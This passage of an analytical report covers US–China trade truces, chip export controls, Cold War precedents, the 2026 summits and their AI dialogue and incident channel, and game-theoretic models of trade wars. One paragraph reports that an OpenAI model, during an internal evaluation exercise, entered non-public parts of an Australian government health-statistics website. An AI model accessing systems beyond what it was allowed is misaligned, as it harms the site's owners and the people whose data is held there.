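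The controls also have opposing effects on Huawei. The ban on selling finished chips gives Huawei customers and revenue, while the ban on selling chipmaking machines limits how many chips it can supply. Judging by Huawei's output, the machine ban has had the larger effect so far, but that may not last. In Rhodium Group's projection of strict enforcement, the American advantage in 2030 is 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and only 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. By then, the advantage depends more on Chinese production than on American enforcement.

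### Three positions on selling chips

Supporters of strict controls think a lead in compute matters most at the frontier. Rhodium Group traces the current argument to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. If that process gives the leading country a decisive advantage within months, delaying China by even a year could be worth losing a great deal of revenue. Some supporters add that the United States can safely slow its own developers only if China is slower too. On this view, the controls are justified even if they anger Beijing and help Huawei grow.

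Opponents expect progress to be more gradual, so they think the controls gain little time and create a competitor. ITIF argues that American chip firms need worldwide sales to pay for their next generation of products and that cutting them off from China strengthens Huawei. Huang has argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing mostly declined the H200 when Washington offered it in 2026, which counts against his argument. Opponents can reply that Beijing would have been less wary if the United States had not spent three years showing that it might cut off supplies. Both points may be right, in which case selling freely before 2022 might have kept China dependent, but resuming sales now will not.

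CSIS objects more to bargaining over the controls than to the controls themselves. It warns that if Washington trades away a rule it once called essential to security, allies will doubt the next rule and hesitate to impose it on their own firms. American companies have also lost business because of licensing delays. In a CSIS survey in March 2026, 56% of chip and technology firms reported average waits of more than 180 days for a licence, and 54% had lost sales as a result.

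Phillips-Robins and Tan propose a middle course of selling China a capped number of chips about as good as those it can already make in quantity. Huawei would then face competition at home, but China would not benefit automatically from each American advance. The H200 is too powerful to qualify, with about 32% more processing power than the best Chinese chip available when they wrote. They also think the January cap is too loose, since it could allow sales of up to 2 million H200s. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so sales on that scale would add some 70% to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. They suggest keeping the American advantage at about 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House committee on China, would stop sales whenever it fell below 10 to 1.

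A cap of this kind depends on China's stock of computing power, which nobody knows well. Suppose the ratio is exactly 10 to 1 when China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If China had 1.8 million, the low end of ChinaTalk's range, the same American stock would give a ratio of almost 16 to 1, and Moolenaar's rule would allow many more sales. At the high end, 4.8 million, the ratio would be less than 6 to 1 and sales would stop. Estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips, the Trump administration's figure, to about 800,000. The proposal still uses a better test than the existing rules, which judge a chip by how far it trails the American frontier and not by how much it adds to China's stock.

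### What happened to the Cold War controls

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *Hard Then, Harder Now* uses CoCom's record to predict how the chip controls will develop. Philip Hanson, the leading historian of the subject, concluded that CoCom "probably" delayed Soviet military technology. But it became harder to run as it aged.

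Since 2022 the chip controls have spread from a few kinds of chip to memory, chipmaking machines, third countries and rented data centres, much as American export controls grew during the Cold War. American officials had wanted a narrow embargo on military goods, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 they found Western equipment in the factory that had built the trucks used in the invasion. They also began to restrict the knowledge needed to make products. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Members of Congress attacked any official who seemed lenient, so officials found it safer to ban too much.

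The Soviet Union learned to get around the controls. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. Using documents from a defector, the US Defense Department calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The department wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to stress the damage, but the CIA also found that the Soviets were catching up faster than expected. But Soviet industry was poor at absorbing the technology it obtained, which the study considers perhaps the main reason the gap lasted. Chinese firms are much better at using foreign technology, as Huawei has shown.

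The present controls have one advantage over those of the Cold War. A machine tool that the Soviets bought in the 1980s could make quiet submarine propellers for many years, but an AI chip loses much of its value when a faster one appears. Smugglers therefore have to keep bringing in new chips, which gives investigators more chances to catch them.

The study also shows that bargaining over export controls is older than CSIS suggests. Presidents Carter and Reagan restricted exports to punish Soviet conduct, and State Department officials sometimes favoured easing controls to encourage arms control agreements. American companies complained that "light switch" diplomacy made planning impossible, and allies objected to the use of security rules for political aims.

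Exceptions also weakened the allies' discipline in enforcing export controls. During détente in the 1970s, allied governments requested thousands of exceptions a year, and as Washington asked for more, the other governments did too. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine refused to sell the Soviets its most advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were already selling them similar ones. The Dutch and Japanese governments now restrict their own firms' sales of chipmaking equipment to China at Washington's request, while Washington licenses Nvidia's chip sales there for a fee.

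## The 2026 truce renewals and the US–China talks on AI

The Busan truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. Trump and Xi met three times that year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and extended the truce once, by two months. They are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their meetings began to cover AI in September, when the two governments announced a regular dialogue on it and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

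### The Supreme Court and the emergency tariffs

Much of the American side of the truce lost its legal basis before the first of these summits. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not let a president impose tariffs. Trump had used that law for both the fentanyl tariff and the reciprocal tariff. The ruling ended the 20 points of those tariffs that the United States had kept at Busan and the 24 points it had suspended. The Section 301 tariffs of 2018–19 rest on a different law and stayed in force. Trump put the average tariff after Busan at 47%. Subtracting 20 points leaves about 27%, still well above the 19% or so that Bown estimated after Phase One.

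Trump quickly imposed a replacement under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a tariff of up to 15% for 150 days unless Congress extends it. The main options for higher or longer tariffs are Sections 301 and 232, which both require an investigation first. The ruling took away Washington's fastest tariff threat, because increases as fast as those of April 2025, which rested on the emergency law, would be much harder under the other laws. It did not affect China's rare earth licences.

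Washington still had ways to rebuild the tariffs. Its investigation into China's compliance with Phase One, opened before Busan, could have provided grounds for new tariffs under Section 301. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* reports that in May the two governments appeared to have agreed on how to restore the voided tariffs, but the terms are not public. China may have accepted this because restoring tariffs to the Busan level was better than facing a series of new investigations with no agreed ceiling on the resulting tariffs.

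When the governments extended the truce in September, the original tariff suspension no longer had legal force. The other main American concessions, the suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and of port fees, did not depend on the emergency law, and neither did China's suspension of its October rare earth controls. The extended truce was therefore mainly about export controls.

### Purchases and a trade council in Beijing

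Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists these Chinese promises, among others:

- to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year until 2028 (less in 2026, in proportion to the months left), on top of the soybeans promised after Busan;
- to buy an initial 200 Boeing aircraft;
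- to renew the expired import approvals of more than 400 American beef plants;
- to "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, and about restrictions on the sale of rare earth processing equipment.

The farm and aircraft pledges are easier to keep than the broad Phase One targets, because the Chinese state controls many of the buyers. The minerals pledge is much weaker because it has no quantities or dates. Shortages were still on the list six months after Busan, which suggests that the general licences on the White House's Busan list had not solved the problem.

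The two presidents also created a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods" and a Board of Investment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* calls the boards a "management device" and points out that the term "non-sensitive goods" leaves out advanced chips, AI and export controls.

Each government again published its own account. *U.S. says China to buy $17 billion of agricultural goods annually* (Roy, 2026) reported that China's account included tariff cuts, while the American one did not mention tariffs. China's main account did not name rare earths, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Each side thus emphasized what it wanted from the other, as both had after Busan.

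### Two more months in Washington

Before Xi's visit to Washington, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, described the summit as a "maintenance check" on the promises made in Beijing. It wanted to judge the meeting by whether China had kept its promises rather than by the number of new agreements. American buyers of rare earths had reason to share that concern, because Chinese shipments to the United States had fallen over the year to April.

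Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an extension of the truce on 23 September, the day Xi arrived. *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026) reported that Xi's written statement did not mention a trade deal and that China's embassy had no immediate comment. China included the extension in its list of summit results three days later, and on 28 September its commerce ministry confirmed the new expiry date of 10 January 2027. The ministry said the extra time would let both sides evaluate how they had carried out their arrangement, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

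The governments did not explain why they chose two months when they had agreed to a year in Busan. The short extension put the deadline after two more meetings of the leaders, which kept some pressure on both to deliver. It also made planning difficult for companies, since an American importer ordering goods in October for delivery in February could not know which rules would apply when they arrived. China's commerce ministry nevertheless described the policy environment as "relatively stable and predictable".

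The leaders endorsed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's goods, slightly less than the first American tariff list of July 2018 covered. China's list is mostly farm products such as corn, wheat, dairy and meat, while the American list is mostly consumer goods. China also agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times puts that amount at roughly 2% of China's coal imports each year.

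### No tariff change in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Six months after the Beijing summit, the Board of Trade had still not completed the tariff cuts, although both governments had chosen the goods for being uncontroversial. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House had said in September that the board was already operating. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described a video meeting on 13 November as the board's first.

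The Shenzhen APEC summit ended without tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). American officials had said before the trip that they would announce no Board of Trade agreements there. Trump and Xi also met Russian President Putin that day, and the three issued a declaration on global security. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that this meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

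The tariff cuts and the future of the truce therefore appear to depend on the Miami summit, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The summit would leave less than four weeks before the expiry date. Trump has some reason to want a deal, since Republicans lost heavily in the November midterm elections. Ng quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thinks a farm agreement could help Trump in agricultural states and is much easier to reach than one on chips.

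### How AI entered the summits

American and Chinese leaders and officials discussed AI before the trade truce. The table shows how much of each discussion both governments put on record.

| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | Reported by one side only | Body or procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | That the talks took place and covered AI risks | American complaints about Chinese misuse of AI; Chinese complaints about American restrictions | None afterwards |
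| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Nothing of substance | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | An American agenda for the dialogue; an agreed name for the technology | Both announced, but without published procedures |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No common text | "Guardrails"; a human role in military decisions | None announced |

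The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024 were the first US–China government talks devoted to AI. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them at a summit in California the previous November, and diplomats and national security officials led them. The two governments issued no joint statement, set no date for a second round and held none before Biden left office. China used the meeting to protest against American restrictions on its AI industry, so the chip dispute entered the AI talks even though they were separate from trade negotiations.

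Biden and Xi got further at the APEC summit in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments' accounts recorded the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the most precise commitment on AI between the two countries, but it has no means of verification. Neither government could easily check whether the other had kept it, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most secret. The commitment was also easy to make, since neither government had announced any plan to let software decide on a launch.

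The American account of the Beijing summit in May 2026 does not mention AI. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) still credited the meeting with bringing AI issues into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". The sociologist Junmin Wang wrote in DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, that the summit produced almost nothing on science and technology. The published American terms support Wang's view, though the summit may have helped prepare for September.

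### The dialogue and the incident channel

In September, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations before Xi's visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The leaders then announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House and Chinese texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe them in nearly the same terms this time, though the White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026".

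They differ more visibly over the name. The White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue and says the leaders agreed to use that term, which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives China's list, calls it the AI Dialogue throughout. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people. Here it seems to be only a new label for AI, but the governments will need to agree on which systems the forum covers.

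EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, two days before Shenzhen, public statements also did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report, or what either side should do after an alert. The governments had not announced a date for the November exchange. Bessent expected the American side to bring up safety checks before the release of advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, but China's summary included neither topic.

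The missing threshold could matter a great deal. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If a Chinese company's model did the same to an American agency, officials in Washington would not be able to tell at first whether it was an accident or a state-sponsored attack. A prompt message from Beijing might help, but only if Chinese officials had learned of the incident, thought it serious enough to report, and expected Washington to believe them. Christopher LaRoche makes a similar argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about technical events that look like attacks.

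An incident channel still requires less of the two governments than a limit on AI development would. A government can report an accident without accepting inspectors or slowing its companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even these. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum would give the two countries a separate channel if an AI incident involved armed forces.

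### What "guardrails" meant in Shenzhen

Reports from Shenzhen are less consistent. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same APEC gathering Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi called for safety coordination between the two countries. Rejecting global rules is compatible with accepting a bilateral arrangement, but neither government has published one.

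On 20 November Bessent gave the most specific account, in a television interview reported by AsiaOne. He first said that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second would allow that drone to act alone once a person had approved the operation. Involvement is also a weaker requirement than control, the word both governments used in Lima.

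The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more military activity than the Lima statement, but the evidence for it is much thinner. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. If the two governments later disagree about what they promised, they will have no common text to consult, as happened when the Osaka pause of 2019 ended.

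### The chip rule as a test

The Geneva talks ended without a date for the next round, and officials had no leaders' meeting at which they would have to report progress. Connecting AI to the trade summits solved this problem. The leaders planned four meetings in 2026 and needed results to announce at each one. An AI dialogue was convenient because it gave both leaders something to announce without requiring either to make concessions on tariffs, chips or minerals. Bessent handled both AI and trade for the United States, so he could reach the president as easily about one as the other.

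The arrangement also means a dispute over trade or technology can disrupt the AI talks. China has broken off security talks over other disputes before. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, it suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

The chip rule of 16 November 2026, which restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, came three days before the Shenzhen summit. Beijing condemned the rule and threatened countermeasures, but the summit went ahead. Xi met Trump at the airport, something he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, Ng reports. The leaders discussed AI, neither withdrew from the September arrangements, and the truce stayed in force. The fear that one new export control would end the AI talks did not come true in the days around the summit.

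The AI talks did not restrain the dispute over technology either. Washington issued the rule despite an AI dialogue due that month, and four days after the summit it put the suspected chip smuggler Megaspeed on the Entity List. By 2 November China had proposed export controls on AI, biopharmaceutical and solar technology, according to a China Briefing headline. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". That may be right for a promise about human involvement, which neither country needs to break to stay ahead in AI. The claim would be harder to defend for safety checks that required a company to reveal what its models can do.

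It is hard to tell how much the rule harmed the AI talks, because expectations for Shenzhen were already low. The lack of a joint text on AI might reflect Chinese anger over chips, Trump's dislike of global rules or the length of the meeting. China also had unusually strong reasons to remain polite, since it was hosting the APEC summit and a public break would have endangered a truce that still had seven weeks to run.

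The rule will also hurt China more later than it did in November. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so Chinese companies could keep renting many of the same chips during the summit. The truce expires before then. If Trump and Xi extend it in Miami without settling the dispute over rented chips, Chinese companies could start losing access to compute while officials are still working out how to staff the incident channel.

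The governments currently have no obvious place to resolve such a dispute beforehand. The Board of Trade handles non-sensitive goods, which exclude advanced chips, and the AI dialogue covers AI's risks and benefits but has no stated authority over export controls. Chinese officials can raise chips in the AI dialogue, as they did in Geneva, or leave them to the presidents. An incident channel would be less exposed to these disputes if technical staff ran it continuously, regardless of the summits, and the governments would need it most when relations were at their worst.

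## Promises, threats and ways out across the cases

Five of the seven cases are episodes in the rivalry between the United States and China, and Donald Trump was president for all or part of each.

| Case | What triggered escalation | Speed of reply | What stopped it | Length of the pause | Who enforced it | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoot-Hawley and retaliation, 1930–32 | An American tariff act | Canada before the act passed, others within weeks or months | No deal; Washington did not answer the retaliation | None | Nobody | High duties; Empire preferences |
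| Tariff truce and reciprocal agreements, 1930–37 | Falling farm prices | At least three months under the truce's terms | Truce never took effect; American deals with one country at a time | One conference in 1933; the 1934 Act ran for three years at a time | Washington could withhold tariff cuts | Quotas and clearing agreements |
| US–China tariff rounds, 2018–19 | American tariffs on Chinese goods | 0–22 days | The truces in the next row | – | Nobody; both bypassed the WTO | Most of the tariffs |
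| Truces and Phase One, 2018–20 | American charges that China had backtracked | About three weeks | A purchase deal and a small tariff cut | 160 days, 33 days, then over four years | Each government judged the other | An average American tariff of about 19% |
| Escalation and Busan truce, 2025 | American tariffs, then the Affiliates Rule | 0–3 days in spring, 10 in autumn | Matching suspensions | 90 days, extended; then one year | Each government | Tariff of about 39%; rare earth licences |
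| Chip controls, 2022–26 | American fears about Chinese AI | Years, mainly through substitution | No settlement; some licences for a fee | About a year without major new controls | The US Commerce Department | The controls; China's drive to replace American chips |
| Truce renewals and AI talks, 2026 | The November chip rule | One day, in words only | Neither side took a further step | Two more months | Each government; nobody for the AI promises | The chip rule; rare earth licences |

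China's fastest replies came in April 2025, during the steepest escalation, although a faster reply should deter better. Trump was then raising tariffs on any country that retaliated. Speed may still have shortened the dispute, since the two governments agreed to cut their tariffs a month later, whereas the slower rounds of 2018–19 lasted eighteen months.

Tariffs sometimes rose even during pauses in the tariff rounds. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal point out that the Biden administration raised tariffs on electric vehicles and some other goods, although Phase One was supposed to have calmed the dispute.

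### What made promises last

The American tariff agreements that began in 1934 outlasted every other promise in the table. Exporters on both sides would have lost sales if the agreements were repealed, so repeal had organised opponents. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, see a similar effect in China's entry to the WTO in 2001. China had to reform its economy to qualify, and the reforms gave officials and well-connected business owners an interest in keeping them.

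Many recent American deals lack such defenders. In *Reciprocal in Name Only*, Appleton counts nine signed "Agreements on Reciprocal Trade", with countries from Argentina to Taiwan, and regards them as a break with eighty years of practice. *Trump's Trade Deals Won't End the Harm Caused by His Tariffs* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) reports that most EU goods face a 15% American tariff under the deal with the European Union, compared with an average of 1.47% before Trump's second term. European exporters may prefer 15% to a higher tariff, but they have less to defend than Swedish match makers had in the 1930s.

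Trade wars also weaken the groups that would defend a truce. When China promised to buy soybeans after Busan, the Cato Institute noted that even if China bought the full amount, its purchases would be lower than before the 2025 fight and far lower than before 2018. Chinese importers had moved to other suppliers, especially Brazil. A large stake in trade does not guarantee influence either. Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars in sales to China, and Washington still tightened the chip rules in November 2026.

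None of the pauses had a neutral judge, so we can't tell from these cases whether one would have helped. The best evidence comes from *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014), which compiles 1,412 cases in which governments threatened or imposed economic restrictions, including tariffs, to change another country's policy. The number of cases over trade disputes rose from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s and fell after the WTO opened in 1995. Morgan and colleagues think governments probably took their disputes to the WTO instead. They also suggest that uncertainty about the WTO caused some of the earlier rise, in which case part of the fall was a return to normal.

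*Trump's Vaunted 'Trade Deals' Are Much Less than Meet the Eye* (Lincicome, 2026) counts fourteen US free trade agreements, covering twenty countries, with binding dispute procedures. Lincicome argues that members mostly comply because they want the agreements to last. Under the agreement with Canada and Mexico, 99.85% of US–Canada trade was duty-free in 2024. But Lincicome also says Trump's tariffs have violated all fourteen agreements. Binding dispute procedures seem to help governments that already want to keep a deal, but to do little against a large country that does not. The WTO is also unlikely to be revived soon, since Levinson (2026) finds no major trading nation eager to take the necessary steps.

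Simultaneous, reversible steps have the best record over short periods. At Busan, China and the United States suspended matching tariffs, port fees and export controls, and those suspensions held for the full year. If one government had cheated, the other could have restored its own measure within days, so neither risked much by agreeing. Agreements that required one side to commit first fared worse. Under Phase One, Washington cut tariffs at the start, while China had two years to make its purchases and missed the target. Under the 1930 convention, governments had to decide whether to ratify before they knew who else would, and most waited.

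Because these steps are reversible, they are a poor basis for long-term plans. A company will not build a factory because of a suspension that expires in two months. Matching each other's steps also requires measures that both sides can observe, so it works better for tariffs than for export licences.

### Bargaining with a rival that is growing stronger

Even a promise with supporters at home may fail if one side expects to become much stronger. Liu and Wen model this version of the commitment problem for trade wars. In their model, a rising country and a declining one share a market. In each period the rising country proposes how to divide it, and the declining country either accepts or starts a trade war, whose winner takes the market permanently. The rising country also controls a trade barrier that shrinks the market, which it can remove but not restore.

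Suppose the open market is worth 1 in each period, and both countries value a payoff next period half as much as the same payoff now, so the market is worth 2 in total over all periods. The declining country has an 80% chance of winning a trade war today and a 50% chance from the next period on, and fighting costs it 0.1.

- **With the market open**, fighting now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. The rising country can offer at most the whole market for this period, worth 1. After that, the declining country can count only on what it could win by fighting later, 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is worth 0.45 today. Peace is worth at most 1.45, so it fights.
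- **With a barrier that cuts the market to 0.7**, fighting now is worth 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.02, because a trade war would freeze the barrier in place. Peace is worth up to 0.7 + 0.45 = 1.15, because the rising country will open the market once the balance of power has shifted. The declining country accepts.

In general, if p₁ is the declining country's chance of winning now, p its chance later and d the discount factor, peace with an open market requires its cost of fighting to be at least:

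((p₁ − d × p) ÷ (1 − d) − 1) ÷ (1 − d)

In this example that is 0.2, twice the actual cost. With the barrier, any cost is enough. The rising country must also prefer peace with a smaller market to opening the market and fighting over it. Here it does, because it gets 0.68 from peace and 0.4 minus its own costs from a fight.

Liu and Wen argue that China's high barriers helped keep the peace before 2001 and that removing them made the trade war of 2018 more likely. The history fits this argument only loosely. The first tariffs came seventeen years after China joined the WTO, and Liu and Wen also give other reasons for the earlier calm, including the Cold War and an American hope that trade would make China democratic. No real trade war has given its winner the whole market, although they say their result needs only that a trade war make later opening much less likely. Their model is about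 barriers that the rising country controls, so it does not justify the tariffs Washington kept after Phase One.

A second model points the other way. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) covers disputes that could end in armed conflict. Each leader privately knows how much a war would hurt and announces a figure for that harm. If the two figures add up to more than zero, the country with the higher one makes a concession and peace holds. Otherwise the talks fail. Leaders who understate the harm get better terms, so talks sometimes fail even when peace would be better for the two countries combined.

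Let A and B be the percentages of consumption that the two countries would lose in a war, and let η measure how much private information the leaders have. Then:

chance of peace = ((A + B) ÷ η)², up to a maximum of 100%

average concession by the first country = (A − B) ÷ 2

A country that trades less with its rival has to concede less to keep the peace, but peace also becomes less likely because both sides have less to lose if it fails.

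Mayer and colleagues estimate the losses from war, A and B, at about 14.4% each for the United States and China in 2018. Most of that is wartime damage to production, and only about 1.3 points come from lost trade. They set η at about 28.8, the sum of the two losses, so that peace is certain in that year. If decoupling lowered both losses to 14.2%, the chance of peace would be (28.4 ÷ 28.8)², or about 97%. The full model also gives a drop of roughly 3 points for a 25% rise in the cost of importing from China.

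The United States gains little bargaining power in return. China's loss also falls, because it depends less on American customers, so the average concession hardly changes. In the model, the best American tariff on Chinese goods is 8%, compared with 13% if Washington ignores the risk of war. The 13% tariff is best only if the initial chance of peace is below 60%.

The size of the extra risk depends heavily on η. Mayer and colleagues assumed that peace was only just certain in 2018, so any loss of trade would make war more likely. They also tried less safe starting points but not safer ones. If η were 2% lower, the same decoupling would leave peace certain.

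The models reach different conclusions about barriers because they make different assumptions about trade during peace. In Liu and Wen's, the barrier will come down if peace lasts, so the declining country has future trade to protect. In the other model, the barrier reduces the trade that a war would destroy. In both, a country has more reason to keep the peace when peace offers trade that a fight would prevent. A barrier that everyone expects to be permanent offers no such trade, which makes it worrying that firms came to see the 2018 tariffs as less likely to end.

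### How often tariff threats came true

Bloomberg Economics counted 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations between Trump's election in November 2024 and late January 2026. According to Treasury & Risk (2026), Trump had fully carried out about a quarter of them and had withdrawn or not yet imposed about 43%. The remaining third or so presumably includes partial tariffs and open investigations. Bloomberg analysts Nicole Gorton-Caratelli and Chris Kennedy found that he tended to retreat from the most dramatic threats, such as those that endangered the truce with China.

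Investors already had a name for this pattern, "Taco", for "Trump always chickens out". South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump carries out only 1 in 4 tariff threats* traces the term to the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong, who used it to describe investors who sold shares after a threat and bought them back after Trump backed down.

The count makes Trump's threats look emptier than they were. It gives a threat against one country's films the same weight as a tariff on most of the world. *IEEPA Tariffs Are Down from April Threats* (York and Kraschel, 2025) measures size instead. The emergency tariffs that Trump proposed would have added 23.2 percentage points to the average American tariff, and those in force by 17 November 2025 added 10.8, or nearly half. The count also doesn't separate threats that Trump abandoned from threats he dropped because the other government gave way.

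Morgan and colleagues recorded those outcomes separately. They opened a case when a government made a threat linked to a specific complaint, or imposed a restriction without warning. They closed it when the target met the demand, when the sender lifted the restriction or backed down, or when a year passed without further mention of the threat. For each case, they recorded whether the target gave in, the two sides settled, the sender gave in, or nothing changed.

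The sender succeeded in 56% of the cases with a known outcome if settlements count as successes, and in 37.5% if they do not. On the broader definition, it succeeded in 262 of the 567 cases that never went beyond a threat (46%) and in 314 of the 845 in which it acted (37%). Morgan (2025) likewise concludes in *Sanction threats* that threats often work where imposed sanctions fail. Part of the difference is selection, because a government that is willing to give way usually does so before the restriction starts, which leaves the most stubborn governments to face it.

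### Weaker reactions by August 2026

When Trump suspended most of his new tariffs in April 2025, share prices rose by about 8% on average in one day, according to *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026). Prices rose even though a 10% tariff on most countries remained and the rate on China went up. In July 2026 he announced another round of tariffs over child labour, and markets hardly moved. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump keeps making threats. Washington and the world have stopped flinching* (2026) reported in August that European officials had become better at distinguishing his rhetoric from his policies.

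Disbelief was only one reason for the calm. Mexico's economy minister dismissed the July tariffs because they replaced some that the Supreme Court had struck down. A 50% tariff that Trump threatened against Canada covered less than 5% of the goods it sold to the United States, according to CSIS's *The Emperor's Wardrobe Malfunction* (2026).

That Canadian threat also showed the danger of assuming a bluff. One EU diplomat had warned the Inquirer's reporter that Trump "doesn't always chicken out". CSIS described a restrained market reaction in the week of the deadline and did not know whether Trump would back down. On 22 August the talks collapsed and the tariffs took effect. Lincicome reports that Canada retaliated and the United States retaliated in turn.

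Frequent retreats make this kind of accident more likely because public threats stop committing the leader to act. Once voters and foreign governments expect a retreat, backing down does the leader little harm, so the next threat is weaker evidence of what the leader will do. Targets then have more reason to wait, and the leader may have to impose a tariff to be believed.

### What the withdrawn threats won

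Defenders of the strategy reply that a threat may have won concessions before it was withdrawn. In February 2025 Trump delayed tariffs on Canada and Mexico after both made concessions (Pringle, 2025, *Trump crying wolf over tariffs has already convinced Wall Street*). William Reinsch, who wrote the CSIS commentary, thinks Trump tolerates the jokes because he believes he ends up better off even when he retreats. The threat of a 100% tariff in October 2025 may also have helped persuade China to suspend its new rare earth controls, although Washington gave up the Affiliates Rule in the same deal.

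The agreements that followed were slow to arrive and often thin. The White House adviser Peter Navarro predicted 90 deals in 90 days in the spring of 2025, and by 9 July there were two, according to PBS News' *Trump's tariff blitz produces few trade deals but lots of uncertainty* (2025). The administration later announced more than twenty. Lincicome examined them in September 2026 and found that only four, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU, had gone much beyond a press release:

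- Japan told other WTO members that it had made no tariff concessions and could end the arrangement at any time.
- South Korea passed a law to allow $350 billion of investment in the United States, but the investments are moving slowly.
- Britain widened its quotas for American beef and ethanol, but a parliamentary committee found that its main agreements were not legally binding.
- The EU's deal is binding and has been in force since July 2026. It removes duties on American industrial goods that averaged only 1.5%, and the EU can suspend it at the end of the year if American steel and aluminium tariffs do not improve.

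Malaysia's trade minister declared the country's agreement void after the Supreme Court ruling. Lincicome opposes tariffs and judges the deals mainly by how far they opened foreign markets. An administration that also wanted higher tariffs for their own sake would consider the deals more successful. Even so, his list suggests that threats mostly produced promises that governments could make easily and carry out slowly.

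Other governments have meanwhile reduced their exposure to the next threat by making trade agreements with other partners. The EU has signed or implemented agreements with India, Indonesia, Australia and the Mercosur countries, and Britain has joined the Pacific trade pact that Trump left in 2017. These agreements put American exporters at a disadvantage without a retaliatory tariff that Washington could answer.

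### What the pauses had in common

| Pause | Fixed term | Leaders met | What each side could present as a gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1933 | Length of the conference | A conference of governments | Time to negotiate, at almost no cost | Lasted as long as the conference |
| Buenos Aires, 2018 | 90 days, extended | Yes | US: talks on reform in China. China: talks on removing tariffs | US raised tariffs after 160 days |
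| Osaka, 2019 | None | Yes | US: expected farm sales. China: no new tariffs | US announced tariffs after 33 days |
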